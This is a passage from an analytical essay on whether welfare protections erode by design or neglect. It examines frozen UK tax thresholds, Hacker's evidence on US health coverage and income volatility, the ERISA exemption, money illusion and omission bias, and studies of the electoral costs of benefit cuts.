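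In Britain, by contrast, legislation by default raises the personal allowance (the income on which people pay no tax) and the higher-rate threshold with inflation each year. ICAEW's *Budget freeze on personal allowance extended* (2025) explains that a Conservative government suspended that rule from 2022–23 and that Labour extended the freeze until April 2031. The allowance has stayed at £12,570 since April 2021. Because ministers had to act to freeze it, the case is closer to the pension change of 1980 than to the American minimum wage. The new chancellor, John Healey, left the freeze in place in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Income Tax Warning* (2026).

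The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, estimates in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) that between 2022–23 and 2030–31 the freezes will bring 5.2 million more people into income tax and move 4.8 million more into the higher rate. The share of taxpayers on the higher or additional rate is forecast to rise from 15% in 2021–22 to 24% in 2030–31. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates in *Personal tax and benefits* (2025) that the latest extension alone will cost a basic-rate taxpayer £220 and a higher-rate taxpayer £600 in 2030–31.

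Frozen thresholds also increase what a government gains when inflation is higher than expected. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), an extra percentage point on both earnings and prices would raise income tax and National Insurance receipts by about £7 billion a year. If the thresholds rose with prices, the gain would be around £2.5 billion smaller. The Liberal Democrats want to raise the personal allowance to £15,000 and the higher-rate threshold to £56,000 (Cooper, *Is raising income tax thresholds the right thing to do?*, 2026).

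Unlike some frozen taxes, fuel duty brings in less money in real terms when it is frozen, because it is a fixed number of pence per litre. By November 2025, British governments had announced increases and then postponed them for 16 years in a row. The Office for Budget Responsibility put the total cost to the Treasury at £120 billion by 2026–27, and in October 2026 Healey delayed the next increase again, until July 2027.

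## Did American social protection erode by design or by neglect?

Hacker's evidence of drift in the United States was mostly about how many people had any protection, and his main case was health insurance. Most working-age Americans get it through an employer, and the federal government encourages this by not taxing the insurance as pay, a tax break worth more than $188 billion in 2004. Federal law left employers free to decide whether to offer insurance, so the tax break could stay the same while fewer workers benefited from it.

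### How far coverage fell

Hacker reported in 2004 that private insurance covered more than 80% of Americans at its peak in the mid-1970s and less than 70% by the early 1990s. The share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66% in 1979 to 54% in 1998. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. These low-paid workers lost about 38% of their coverage, compared with 18% for all workers.

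Employers also became less willing to insure workers' families and asked workers to pay more of the cost, which led some workers to turn insurance down. By the early 2000s, about 43 million Americans went the whole year without insurance, and that number had been growing by about a million a year for more than a decade. Almost nine in ten of them lived in a family headed by at least one worker.

Public programmes made up part of the loss. In the 1980s Congress extended Medicaid, the federal and state programme for people on low incomes, and in 1997 it created a similar programme for children. Hacker thought these expansions important but too small to offset the private decline. Medicare, the public insurance for the elderly, kept its basic structure, but medical costs rose faster than its spending, and beneficiaries came to spend a larger share of their income on medical care than when the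 programme began in 1965.

One set of figures seems to contradict this account. A reader named Martin James, replying to *Jacob Hacker* (Farrell, 2006), a review of Hacker's book *The Great Risk Shift*, cited federal data showing that patients paid 39.6% of the country's health costs out of pocket in 1970 but only 15.1% in 2004. James added that the $250 deductible of the 1970s, the amount a patient pays before insurance starts, had not risen with inflation, which is also drift but helped patients. The two sets of figures are compatible, however. Insurers and governments were paying a larger share of a much larger bill, which did little for people without insurance. Retirees could also pay a smaller share of their health costs and still spend more of their income on them.

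### Did family incomes become less stable?

Hacker also argued that the risks themselves had grown, so unchanged programmes had more to protect people from. He and Nigar Nargis of the University of Dhaka used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968. They found that the variance of family income over time, a measure of how widely it swings, more than doubled between 1974 and 1998. Hacker wrote that family income was roughly five times as unstable at the peak in the mid-1990s as in the early 1970s.

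In 2007 the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reported that the variability of individual workers' earnings had changed little since 1980. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the finding in *How has income volatility evolved?* (2007) after readers asked whether Hacker's results held up. But *Trends in Earnings Variability Over the Past 20 Years*, by the CBO's economists Dahl, DeLeire and Schwabish (2007), covered only earnings, and the CBO warned that family income might have followed a different trend. Family income also depends on a second earner, on benefits and on whether a couple stays together.

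In *Recent Trends in the Variability of Individual Earnings and Household Income*, Dahl, Schwabish and DeLeire (2008) combined a Census Bureau survey with Social Security earnings records to count the households whose income changed by 25% or more in a year. About a quarter had such a change between 2004 and 2005, and the share had been roughly constant since the mid-1980s.

Hacker had already answered a preliminary version of this result in The New Republic's *Say It Ain't So, Cbo*. He pointed out that the CBO's comparison began just after two deep recessions, when by his figures volatility had already been rising for fifteen years. He also objected to how the CBO matched survey respondents to their earnings records. The CBO left out those it could not match, who made up more than 40% of the survey in 2002, up from around 15% in 1984. If people with unstable incomes were harder to match,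 the CBO would have missed a rise in volatility.

Hacker also revised his own estimate. In the Economic Policy Institute's *The Rising Instability of American Family Incomes, 1969-2004*, he and Elisabeth Jacobs stopped using a companion dataset that included estimated taxes, because they had found inconsistencies in it, and removed the top and bottom 1% of incomes. They estimated that variance had risen by 99% between 1973 and 2004, with much of the rise before 1985. They warned that the sharp increase of the early to mid-1990s coincided with changes in how the PSID collected its data. This makes it hard to rely on the fivefold peak in Hacker's 2004 article.

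Dynan, Elmendorf and Sichel (2012), in *The Evolution of Household Income Volatility*, used the same survey but a simpler measure. For each household they calculated the change in income over two years as a percentage of its average income in the first and last of those years:

100 × (Y₂ − Y₀) / ½(Y₂ + Y₀)

Y₀ is income at the start and Y₂ is income two years later. A household that goes from $50,000 to $30,000 has lost $20,000, which is half the average of the two incomes, so the formula gives a fall of 50%, although an ordinary percentage would be 40%. Dynan and her co-authors then took the standard deviation of these changes across all households, a measure of how widely they vary. The standard deviation rose by about 30% between 1971 and 2008.

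Much of the gap between 99% and 30% arises because the first figure measures variance and the second measures standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the variance raises the standard deviation by only about 41%. When Hacker and Jacobs used a measure closer to Dynan's, they found an increase of 51%.

| Source | What was measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
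| Hacker | Variance of family income | 1974–1998 | More than doubled |
| Hacker and Jacobs | Variance of family income | 1973–2004 | Up 99% |
| Hacker and Jacobs | Standard deviation of two-year changes | 1971–2004 | Up 51% |
| Dynan and colleagues | Standard deviation of two-year changes | 1971–2008 | Up about 30% |
| Dahl and colleagues | Share of households with yearly changes of 25% or more | 1984–2005 | Roughly flat |

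Dynan and her co-authors could not trace their disagreement with the CBO's economists to any one cause, but they identified some likely ones. The CBO's economists left out self-employment income, and doing so tends to reduce the upward trend. In a later version, they also removed the largest 2% of rises and falls in each year. This would have hidden some of the increase in volatility, because Dynan's group had found that most of it came from very large changes. The CBO's economists distrusted the survey because the Census Bureau fills in missing answers with estimates and had done so more often over time. When they dropped the households with estimated answers, the upward trend shrank.

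*Reconciling Trends in U.S. Male Earnings Volatility* (Moffitt, Bollinger and colleagues, 2022) later settled part of the question by comparing six data series, three from surveys and three from administrative records, and treating them as similarly as possible. Men's earnings became more volatile in the 1970s and early 1980s and showed no significant trend after that. This does not settle what happened to family income, for the reason the CBO gave in 2007.

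The evidence therefore still supports a rise in income instability since the early 1970s, of roughly 30% to 50% in standard deviations. Even Winship, a prominent sceptic, had put the increase at "under one-third" in his 2009 study of the PSID. He later accused politicians, activists and journalists of feeding Americans' insecurity to promote an economic agenda, in *Bogeyman Economics* (2012). It is still unclear whether family incomes became less stable after the mid-1980s.

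Even a firm estimate of volatility would provide only part of the evidence Hacker needed. The figures include drops in income among people who chose to work fewer hours as well as among those who lost their jobs. Volatility also measures the risks families face, whereas drift depends on how much protection they have against those risks too. Dynan and colleagues found that changes in benefits and other transfers offset only a small part of the changes in households' other income. That fits Hacker's argument, but benefits could always have offset little, in which case there was no drift.

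### The exemption for self-insured employers

Hacker's "textbook example" of drift stems from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). Before ERISA, only the states regulated private health insurance. Most employers bought insurance from companies that covered many workplaces, so one firm's healthy workers helped pay for another firm's sick workers.

Congress wrote ERISA mainly to protect pensions. Almost nobody noticed at the time that it also exempted self-insured health plans from state regulation. A plan is self-insured if the employer pays its workers' medical claims itself, even if it hires an insurance company to process them.

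Suppose two firms have 1,000 workers each. Medical care costs an average of $2,000 a year per worker at the first firm and $6,000 at the second, where the workers are older. An insurer that covers both and charges them the same rate needs $4,000 per worker to break even. If the first firm insures itself, it pays $2,000 per worker, and the insurer has to charge the second firm $6,000. Total medical costs stay the same, but the firms no longer share them.

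Large employers had this reason to leave the common pool even without the exemption, which gave them another by also shielding them from most lawsuits in state courts. Small firms could not safely follow, because one very expensive illness could overwhelm a plan with twenty members. They stayed with insurers, which now had a stronger incentive to avoid customers likely to need costly care. According to Hacker, people with chronic illnesses and people nearing retirement found it increasingly hard to get insurance.

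The exemption mattered more as the number of uninsured people grew. Congress had not passed a national plan, so expanding coverage fell mostly to the states. But states could not regulate the self-insured plans that many large employers now used. They could tighten the rules for ordinary insurers, but doing so gave employers another reason to self-insure.

Employers then had to defend the exemption. The ERISA Industry Committee, which large companies had founded in 1976, lobbied to preserve and strengthen the ban on state regulation. Conservative politicians and some unions that helped run self-insured plans supported the employers. The technical subject and the many veto points in Congress also helped the exemption's defenders. Hacker found that government regulation of private health plans had changed relatively little since the mid-1970s, even though the plans had changed a great deal.

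There is no evidence in this history that Congress meant the clause to break up the sharing of medical costs. The change began more or less by accident and became deliberate later, when employers discovered what the clause allowed and fought to keep it. The unions' role also makes the change harder to describe as a campaign against the welfare state, since a union could want broader coverage for the country and still protect its own members' plan from fifty sets of state rules.

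### Testing for intent

Scholars have often labelled a case as drift without saying what evidence would show it. Rocco and Thurston (2013) complained that work on drift, conversion and layering lacked clear empirical indicators to tell the three apart, and they proposed some in *From metaphors to measures*. To show that drift was deliberate, a researcher also needs evidence that policymakers knew about the gap, that an update was feasible, and that particular people blocked it.

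Waddan and colleagues argued that a study of drift should also compare policy outcomes, follow how officials implement the reforms meant to correct drift, and consider the period the study covers. Implementation matters because a reform can close a gap only on paper, and the period matters because a government can close a gap years after a study ends.

The family leave bill is the easiest case to judge because an update was clearly within reach and we know who stopped it. Congress passed a bill giving workers the right to take time off for a new child or a serious illness, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed it twice. It became law in 1993, but opponents had whittled it down over more than a decade. It exempted small employers, and the leave was unpaid.

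President Bill Clinton's 1993 health reform proposal is harder to judge. His administration knew about the gap. Its report on the plan said that coverage had widened from the 1940s to the 1970s, and that the number of people without insurance had risen steadily since the start of the 1980s. Hacker identified the plan's opponents as conservatives, employers, insurers and private medical interests. William Kristol, a conservative activist, worried that the reform would be popular. He warned that it would "relegitimize middle-class dependence" on government and restore the Democrats' reputation as protectors of the middle class.

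It is uncertain whether the reform was feasible. Hacker left open whether its supporters had carried it out badly or whether it was "simply doomed to fail". He also thought it failed partly because Americans who already had private insurance feared losing it. A lobby can encourage such fears, but it did not create people's attachment to their existing insurance. Without knowing whether a different bill could have passed, we cannot say how much the opponents' campaign changed the outcome.

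The defeat of Clinton's plan also cannot explain why private coverage began to fall, because coverage had been falling since the beginning of the 1980s and much of the loss came before Congress debated the plan. The defeat can help explain why the gap stayed open. Hacker attributed the decline to medical costs, which rose much faster than the median wage until many employers and workers could no longer afford insurance. Declining union membership and the spread of part-time and temporary work added to the loss.

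The case for neglect starts with rising medical costs, which nobody in Washington planned, and with employers who dropped insurance mostly because of their own budgets. Hacker acknowledged that government was short of money too, listing fiscal constraints among the reasons proposals failed. Farrell, who admired Hacker's book, accepted that at least some of the growth in risk could not be traced to anyone's decisions. But he argued that policymakers could still choose whether to offset it, and that governments in other countries had done so.

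Hacker had some evidence for that comparison. During the 1980s and 1990s, the reduction in inequality from taxes and benefits grew by about 10%, on average, in 12 other rich countries. In the United States, it was slightly smaller in 1997 than in 1986, although inequality before taxes and benefits had risen sharply. This makes it hard to argue that economic change left governments no choice. It is weaker evidence about what Congress could have passed, because the other countries had different parties, unions and lawmaking procedures.

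People who opposed these bills may also have sincerely believed that the bills were bad policy. An employer can think that a leave law will eliminate jobs, and a senator can think that public insurance will make medical care worse. The drift can still be deliberate, because Galvin and Hacker's definition depends on whether policymakers knew what they were declining to do, and someone who votes against an update on principle knows that as well as someone who does it for a campaign donor. Sincerity matters for whether we blame them, but it rules out deliberate drift only if they believed that there was no gap or that the proposed update would not have closed it.

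Some of the best evidence of a long-term plan to weaken social protection concerns layering rather than drift. In 1983 two conservative writers, Stuart Butler and Peter Germanis, advised reformers who could not defeat Social Security to build up a parallel system of private accounts first. Congress made tax-favoured retirement accounts more generous over the following decades, and Hacker saw conservatives following much the same strategy. In 1995 Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, said of traditional Medicare that Republicans would not "get rid of it in Round One" because that would be politically unwise. He wanted private plans to draw people away from it. Such statements show that some conservatives preferred slow change to an open cut, but not who blocked updates to a particular programme.

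On this evidence, design and neglect both played a part, at different stages. Private coverage began to fall mainly because of costs and employers' decisions. Opponents then knowingly blocked some of the responses, most clearly on family leave. On ERISA, Hacker identified the lobby and what it wanted, but not a particular bill that would have passed without its opposition.

### What were the programmes supposed to do?

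Family leave is a questionable example of drift because there was no federal right to it before 1993. Bush's vetoes blocked a new programme rather than letting an old one lose its effect. To call this drift, Hacker has to treat the welfare state as a single institution with the general aim of protecting families from major risks to their income, and then argue that it should have grown as more mothers took paid work. A critic can answer that Congress never promised this, that American law protected people against certain named risks, and that declining to add another is an ordinary political decision.

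Hacker replies that welfare states have aims as well as rules, but this does not tell us how large a programme was supposed to become, so we cannot measure how far it has fallen short. *Stable income and expenses*, an essay on the sociologist Lane Kenworthy's website, has the same problem. It argues that most American social programmes have not shrunk but have not grown enough to keep up with rising insecurity, and how much growth would have been enough depends on what one thinks the programmes were for.

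The objection has less force against the figures on health insurance. The share of workers insured through their own employers, which the tax break for workplace insurance helped to support, fell from 66% to 54%. We can measure that loss against what the policy used to achieve, without supposing that anyone meant it to cover new risks. Medicare's beneficiaries also came to spend more of their income on medical care, though Congress had created the programme to reduce that burden. The coverage figures show directly that existing arrangements for health insurance came to protect people less well. Hacker's evidence gives weaker support to the claim that the country also failed to extend protection to new risks, such as the cost of caring for children while working, because that claim depends on a judgement about what the country owed people.

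### Coverage since 2004

Waddan and colleagues revisited Hacker's two main subjects, health coverage and retirement security, to take account of policy changes since his article. The largest was the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which Congress passed while Democrats controlled both houses and the presidency. It offered states money to extend Medicaid to more poor adults and subsidised private insurance for people who could not get affordable insurance at work. The share of Americans without insurance fell from about 16% in 2010 to about 8% in 2023.

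The later expansion of health coverage does not refute Hacker's account of the years before 2004, but it changes what we can conclude from them. The failure of the Clinton plan delayed a national expansion by 16 years but did not prevent it. People who went without insurance in the meantime were still harmed, and a later reform could not undo that harm.

The Affordable Care Act improved coverage mostly by adding public money and rules around workplace insurance. It applied some federal standards to self-insured plans, such as letting workers' children stay on them until age 26. But it left ERISA's exemption in place, so states still cannot regulate those plans as they regulate ordinary insurance.

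## Why would a slow loss provoke less anger than a cut?

Private health coverage in the United States shrank for about two decades without a law to shrink it. According to Pierson's account of blame, a law with the same effect would have been very hard to pass. Most explanations for the difference concern how people perceive losses and whom they hold responsible. Another concerns the rules of lawmaking, and it would apply even if every voter knew how much they had lost.

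### Judging money by its nominal value

People appear to judge money partly by its stated amount. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys of randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver. Some respondents heard about a company that was making a small profit in a town with high unemployment and no inflation. The company cut pay by 7%, and 62% of them called this unfair. Others heard the same story with inflation at 12% and a pay rise of 5%, and only 22% called that unfair, although the rise leaves workers about 6% worse off in real terms, nearly as large a loss as the cut.

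Kahneman and colleagues explained that people treat their current wage as a reference point, so they see a cut as a loss and a rise as a gain, even when the rise is smaller than inflation. People sometimes judged similar changes differently even without inflation. When a firm that had stopped growing cut wages by 10%, 61% thought it unfair, but only 20% objected when a similar firm dropped a yearly bonus worth 10%.

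Money illusion is the tendency to think in nominal rather than real terms. Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997), in *Money Illusion*, questioned people at Newark airport and in two New Jersey shopping malls, as well as Princeton students. One question described two women who started similar jobs on the same salary. One later got a 2% raise with no inflation, and the other got a 5% raise with 4% inflation. When asked who was doing better in economic terms, 71% of respondents correctly chose the woman with the 2% raise. In a separate group asked who was happier, 64% chose the woman with the 5% raise.

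Mees and Franses (2011), in *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?*, put the same questions to students and technology workers in Beijing. Of those asked which woman was happier, 61% chose the one with the larger nominal raise. They pointed out that airline passengers and Princeton students hardly represent the American public. But when Ziano and colleagues repeated the salary question in 2021, they found an effect of almost the same size as the original.

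Most people could do the arithmetic, then, but expected the women's happiness to follow the nominal raise. Shafir and colleagues concluded that people often think about money in both nominal and real terms, with a bias towards the nominal. A simple value function shows how much difference this could make. Let x be the change from a person's reference point, and suppose they value it at

v(x) = x, if x is zero or more

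v(x) = λx, if x is negative

Here λ (lambda) is how many times more heavily people weigh a loss than an equal gain. This example assumes λ = 2, which is not a figure from these surveys. A 5% cut to a disability benefit of 100 gives x = −5, so v = −10. If the benefit stays at 100 while prices rise by 5%, someone who looks only at the nominal amount sees no change, so v = 0. The benefit's real value falls to about 95.2, so for someone who looks only at buying power, v is about −9.5.

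| What the person looks at | 5% cut, stable prices | Freeze, 5% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal value only | −10 | 0 |
| Both, equally weighted | −10 | −4.8 |
| Real value only | −10 | −9.5 |

Loss aversion widens the gap in the top row but does not create it. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), a person who looked only at the nominal amount would still value the cut at −5 and the freeze at 0.

The Canadian survey probably understates how much people would object to a frozen benefit, because it compared a cut with a raise. Someone who weighs nominal and real value equally, and losses twice as heavily as gains, would score the 7% cut at −14 and the 5% raise under 12% inflation at −3.75. A freeze that reduced buying power as much as that raise did would score −6.25, because it has no nominal gain to offset the loss. Kahneman and colleagues also found that people accepted even nominal pay cuts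 when a firm's profits were under threat, so a government with a large deficit might meet less resistance to an open cut than the 62% figure suggests.

Money illusion also depends on how a question is worded. Shafir and colleagues asked people to imagine selling computers for delivery in two years, either at a fixed price or at whatever the price was by then. When told how inflation would affect real profits, 81% chose the price that would move with inflation, compared with 59% when the question used nominal terms. Campaigners might weaken money illusion by stating a frozen benefit in today's prices, although Mees and Franses found that the real-terms wording did not make people in Beijing more likely to choose the price that would move with inflation. People can also notice inflation more when it is high, and in an experiment by Steinberg just before the 2024 US election, prompting people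 to think about inflation reduced support for the incumbent party.

### Getting used to less

A reference point can fall along with the benefit. In another of the Canadian stories, a photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour, and similar shops start hiring at $7 after a local factory closes. In one version, the owner cuts the employee's pay to $7, and 83% of respondents thought this unfair. In another, the employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, which only 27% thought unfair. The job pays $2 less in both versions, but the replacement was never paid $9 for it.

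New claimants never received the benefit at its earlier value, so they have lost less. Suppose inflation runs at 3% and the disability benefit stays at 100. After ten years, the benefit of someone who has claimed from the start has lost 26% of its buying power. Someone who began claiming after eight years started with a benefit worth 79 in the original prices and has lost less than 6% since then. If people judge their loss against the benefit they started with, erosion should cause the least anger where claimants come and go quickly, as with unemployment benefit. It should be harder to hide from pensioners, who may draw the same payment for 25 years.

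Long-standing recipients may adapt too. Kahneman and colleagues argued that people adopt a wage or price as their reference because it is normal, "not necessarily because it is just", and can come to accept terms they first thought unfair. A recipient who compares each year only with the one before notices a 3% loss each time, but not the accumulated 26%.

A series of small losses can hurt more than one large loss. In Kahneman and Tversky's theory of loss aversion, each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of losing x is 2√x. A single loss of 25 then causes pain of 10, while 25 separate losses of 1 cause pain of 50. So gradual erosion is less painful only if people fail to notice most of the steps or soon forget them.

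The Canadian surveys show that people use different reference points for old and new employees, but not how quickly anyone's reference point moves. It does not always adjust to a slow loss. Thirty years after the government broke the earnings link, British pensioners' groups were still calculating what the pension would have been with it. Reference points can also rise. Kahneman and colleagues noted that some people think it unfair for a firm not to raise pay when its competitors do, and a pensioner who watches wages go up may feel the same about a pension that only keeps pace with prices.

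People also adapt to an enacted cut, since those who claim later never knew the higher rate, but the cut takes the whole amount before anyone has had time to adjust. Legislators can avoid much of the anger by applying the lower rate only to new recipients, much as the shop owner could wait for the employee to leave.

### Blaming acts more than omissions

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to prevent the same harm, which psychologists call omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students about a tennis player, John, who has dinner with a stronger opponent the night before a final. John knows that the house salad dressing contains something the opponent is allergic to. In some endings he recommends the dressing, and in others the opponent orders it unprompted and John says nothing. John wants the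 opponent to fall ill in every version, but 65% of the students rated his silence as less immoral than his recommendation. In another story, a witness to a car accident tries to protect the guilty driver by either lying to the police or keeping quiet, and 68% thought keeping quiet was less bad.

Most of the students who judged John's silence less harshly said that he caused less of the harm by keeping quiet. Spranca and colleagues suggested that people can usually blame another cause when harm follows an omission, in this case the opponent's own choice of dressing. When a legislature leaves a benefit frozen, people can likewise blame inflation.

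In another of their experiments, which was closer to politics, 48 people rated decisions from several points of view, including that of a public health official dealing with an infection. When treatment carried a 20% risk of brain damage and doing nothing carried 15%, they rated the official's decision to treat −68 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. With the risks reversed, they rated the decision to do nothing −38. The worse choice carried the same risk in both cases, but people condemned it more strongly when it involved acting. They still cared about the outcome. Across the different points of view, they preferred doing nothing in only 13% of the comparisons where it was more dangerous.

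The students who read about John could directly compare his words with his silence, and critics suspected that omission bias depended on such comparisons. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, showed each of 313 Americans only one version of each story. People who read about a harmful act still rated it as more immoral than others rated the matching omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average effect of similar size, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations. Politicians who cut benefits are trying to avoid blame, and the effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

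Omission bias may be weaker when people know that somebody meant to cause the harm. In a follow-up by Spranca and colleagues, John was about to recommend the dressing when the opponent ordered it anyway. Thirty-five people thought that John's intentions, or those of the witness in a similar version of the other story, were equally bad whether or not he acted. Only 12 of them still judged the act more harshly than the omission. Duty may matter too, since some of the students who drew no distinction said that the witness had a duty to tell the truth. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an early poster of the meta-analysis, tentatively suggested that the bias is weaker when someone has great responsibility for the person harmed.

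Governments arguably have that kind of responsibility towards people who live on benefits, so voters may excuse them less readily than the students excused John. Omission bias also doesn't obviously protect a senator who votes against raising a benefit. Voting is an act, so the senator is safer if the increase never comes to a vote.

### No vote and no date

A cut has a date and a list of the people who voted for it. Before the vote, a pressure group can warn its members that they will lose 50 a month unless they write to their representatives that week. Afterwards, it can campaign against everyone on the list. At 2% inflation, the disability benefit of 100 loses less than 0.2 in purchasing power in a typical month, and no month stands out as the time to protest.

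Galvin and Hacker argue that drift suits politicians who want to avoid attention, because it is usually less visible than a formal change and harder to trace to any particular group. They add that interest groups, social movements and parties drive the politics of drift more than elections do, according to existing research. This fits the idea that ordinary voters pay little attention to drift, but it does not measure how much of a loss they notice.

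Voters also find it harder to assign blame when several people could have acted. Committee chairs, party leaders and presidents can all blame one another when the minimum wage does not rise. Klar studied this problem by surveying people in 48 American states about COVID-19 precautions, which governors introduced in some places, mayors in others and nobody in the rest. Divided powers can leave voters unsure whom to blame, and party loyalty distorts their judgement further.

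However, people can sometimes see who decided not to update a protection, and when. In March 2022 the British chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced economic measures in a budget statement but decided not to raise benefits such as Universal Credit in line with rising inflation. Polling published a week later in *Stepping up* (Sarygulov, 2022) found very high support for using the benefits system to maintain living standards. But the public was split over whether claimants were already getting enough, so the visibility of the decision did not by itself unite people against it.

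Congress does not decide on the minimum wage each year, so American campaigners have to create their own occasions to raise the issue, such as the anniversary of the last increase. A regular vote does not necessarily draw attention to erosion either, since a legislator could support each extension of the TANF block grant without defending its lost value.

### A comparison nobody has tested

These studies concern employers, tennis players and doctors more than governments. No experiment published since 2020 appears to have compared reactions to an enacted benefit cut with reactions to government inaction that costs people the same amount. *The effect of economic change and elite framing on support for welfare* (Marx and Schumacher, 2016) reports an older experiment on a different question, how economic conditions and political elites' arguments affect support for retrenchment.

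The missing experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could tell all participants that a benefit will buy about 5% less next year, but give different groups different reasons. One group would read that parliament had voted for a cut while prices were stable. A second would read that prices were rising and parliament had done nothing, and a third that parliament had voted down an increase to match inflation. If the defeated increase made people as angry as the cut, but inaction did not, the absence of a vote would matter more than money illusion. If both forms of erosion made people much less angry than the cut, the unchanged nominal amount would probably matter more.

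### Blocking a cut and passing an increase

Hacker points out that vetoes can stop updates as well as cuts. This would be true even if every voter noticed the erosion and was furious about it. For example, a chamber of 100 members might need 60 votes to pass a bill, as the US Senate in effect does for most bills. Some members might want the disability benefit to keep up with prices, while the rest want to reduce it.

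| Members who support the benefit | What the chamber can pass | Real value if prices rise |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | An increase | Maintained |
| 41 to 59 | Nothing | Falls |
| 40 or fewer | A cut | Falls |

When prices are stable, 41 supporters can protect the benefit by blocking a cut, but when prices rise, they need 60 to pass an increase. If 55 members support the benefit, its real value will keep falling, even though most of the chamber wants to preserve it and everyone understands what is happening.

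Galvin and Hacker describe this as the two sides swapping offence and defence. They say the swap favours organised interests with expert knowledge and patience. It also matters more as parties move further apart. In the example, supporters with 55 votes have to win over five opponents, which is much harder if members hardly ever vote with the other party.

This asymmetry explains why anger about drift achieves less, but it doesn't show that people are less angry. Someone who sees little chance of winning 60 votes may not protest, while someone else may be angrier because a minority keeps blocking a popular increase. A lack of protest could therefore mean that people haven't noticed a loss, or that they have noticed and given up.

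Comparing countries can help separate the effects of lawmaking rules from those of voters' psychology. In a chamber that needs only a simple majority, one side or the other can almost always pass a bill. A British government with a solid majority, for example, has the votes to raise a benefit as well as cut it. If it lets the benefit erode for years, vetoes are unlikely to be the main reason. Ministers may want the savings or expect voters not to notice, or voters may care more about something else.

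Supporters also lose the advantage of defending the status quo once a cut passes. They would then need 60 votes in the chamber of 100 to reverse the cut, just as they would to make up for inflation.

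## Do governments pay a higher price for cuts than for erosion?

Governments that cut welfare benefits seem to lose some support in opinion polls, but the largest study of election results found almost no effect on votes. Nobody has measured the political effects of erosion in the same way, so the belief that cuts provoke a backlash and erosion doesn't is based largely on individual cases. In *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years*, Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer were struck by how little of Pierson's theory researchers had tested.

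### Opinion polls after a reform

In *Risky business?*, Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2017) compared changes in pension and unemployment law with support for the governing parties in opinion polls, in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014. For each law, they recorded whether it cut or expanded any of 13 features of a programme, such as the amount it paid, how long people could claim and the age at which they qualified. They estimated how the number of cuts and expansions in one year affected the government's average support in the next. Their full models, which start around 1960, allow for economic growth, inflation, unemployment and the time since the last election.

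| Programme | Effect of one cut (percentage points) | Effect of one expansion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| British pensions | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| British unemployment benefits | −0.6 | +2.3 |
| Danish pensions | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Danish unemployment benefits | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Only the effect of cuts to Danish unemployment benefits was indistinguishable from zero, though the reward for expanding British pensions was marginally significant. Lee and her co-authors could not firmly explain why Danish governments lost support when they made unemployment benefits more generous, but suggested that voters who already thought the benefits were high might have seen the increase as a waste of money.

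If voters weigh losses more heavily than gains, a cut should lose a government more support than an expansion wins. In three of the four programmes, the two effects did not differ significantly in size, and in the fourth, British unemployment benefits, expansions had the larger effect. A government could also offset a cut with an expansion. One cut and one expansion to British pensions in the same year left support about 0.5 points lower, which was not a significant change. In *Giving less by doing more?*, Jensen, Knill and colleagues describe a similar strategy, which they call "expansionary dismantling", in 18 rich countries between 1976 and 2000.

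These results are compatible with loss aversion in politics. Lee and colleagues point out that governments may cut in obscure ways and expand in conspicuous ones, so that voters notice more of the expansions.

The estimates are also less certain than they look. The British ones come from only 53 years of data, and their margins of error rest on the assumption that years under the same party's government resemble one another. With only two groups of years, Labour and Conservative, this method can make the margins of error far too small. Each change also counts once, whatever its size, so when Britain halved the maximum duration of unemployment insurance benefit and raised women's pension age from 60 to 65 in 1995, each counted as one cut.

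Monthly surveys from Germany support the main finding. *Voters’ wrath?* (Arndt, Jensen and Wenzelburger 2021) combines the answers of 329,167 people between 1977 and 2013 with 430 changes to pension and unemployment law. It compares how people intended to vote with how they remembered voting at the last federal election. Cuts lowered support for the government and expansions raised it, and people reacted more strongly to pension reforms than to unemployment reforms. Age affected how strongly people reacted to pension changes, which suggests that they were responding to the reforms and not just tiring of the government. People reacted less when an event such as the fall of the Berlin Wall or the attacks of September 11, 2001 dominated the news.

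### Votes at the next election

Studies of election results have mostly not found that voters generally punish governments for cuts. In 2011 Nathalie Giger and Moira Nelson reported that religious and liberal parties could gain votes by cutting benefits, while other parties neither gained nor lost. They used data on benefits in several rich countries from the 1970s to the early 2000s. Another group of researchers, using the same data source, found that social democratic and Christian democratic parties lost votes when they cut benefits. Most of the religious parties in Giger and Nelson's study were Christian democratic, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

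Ahrens and Bandau (2023), in *The electoral consequences of welfare state changes*, ran a much larger test, following governing parties in 20 rich democracies, 16 of them in Europe, from 1970 to 2019. Each of their 484 observations covers one party's time in government, from the election that brought it to power to the next one. They measured the change in a party's vote as a percentage of its earlier share, so a five-point fall counts as a 12.5% loss for a party that had 40% of the vote and a 50% loss for one that had 10%.

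Ahrens and Bandau measured changes to the welfare state by social spending as a share of the economy, the generosity of pensions and unemployment benefits, and the number of reforms passed. Most of the estimated electoral effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the few significant ones pointed in no consistent direction. This was also true for left-wing parties, for changes made shortly before an election, and for governments that voters could easily hold responsible. Ahrens and Bandau still expected voters to punish a government that did something extreme, such as halving pensions.

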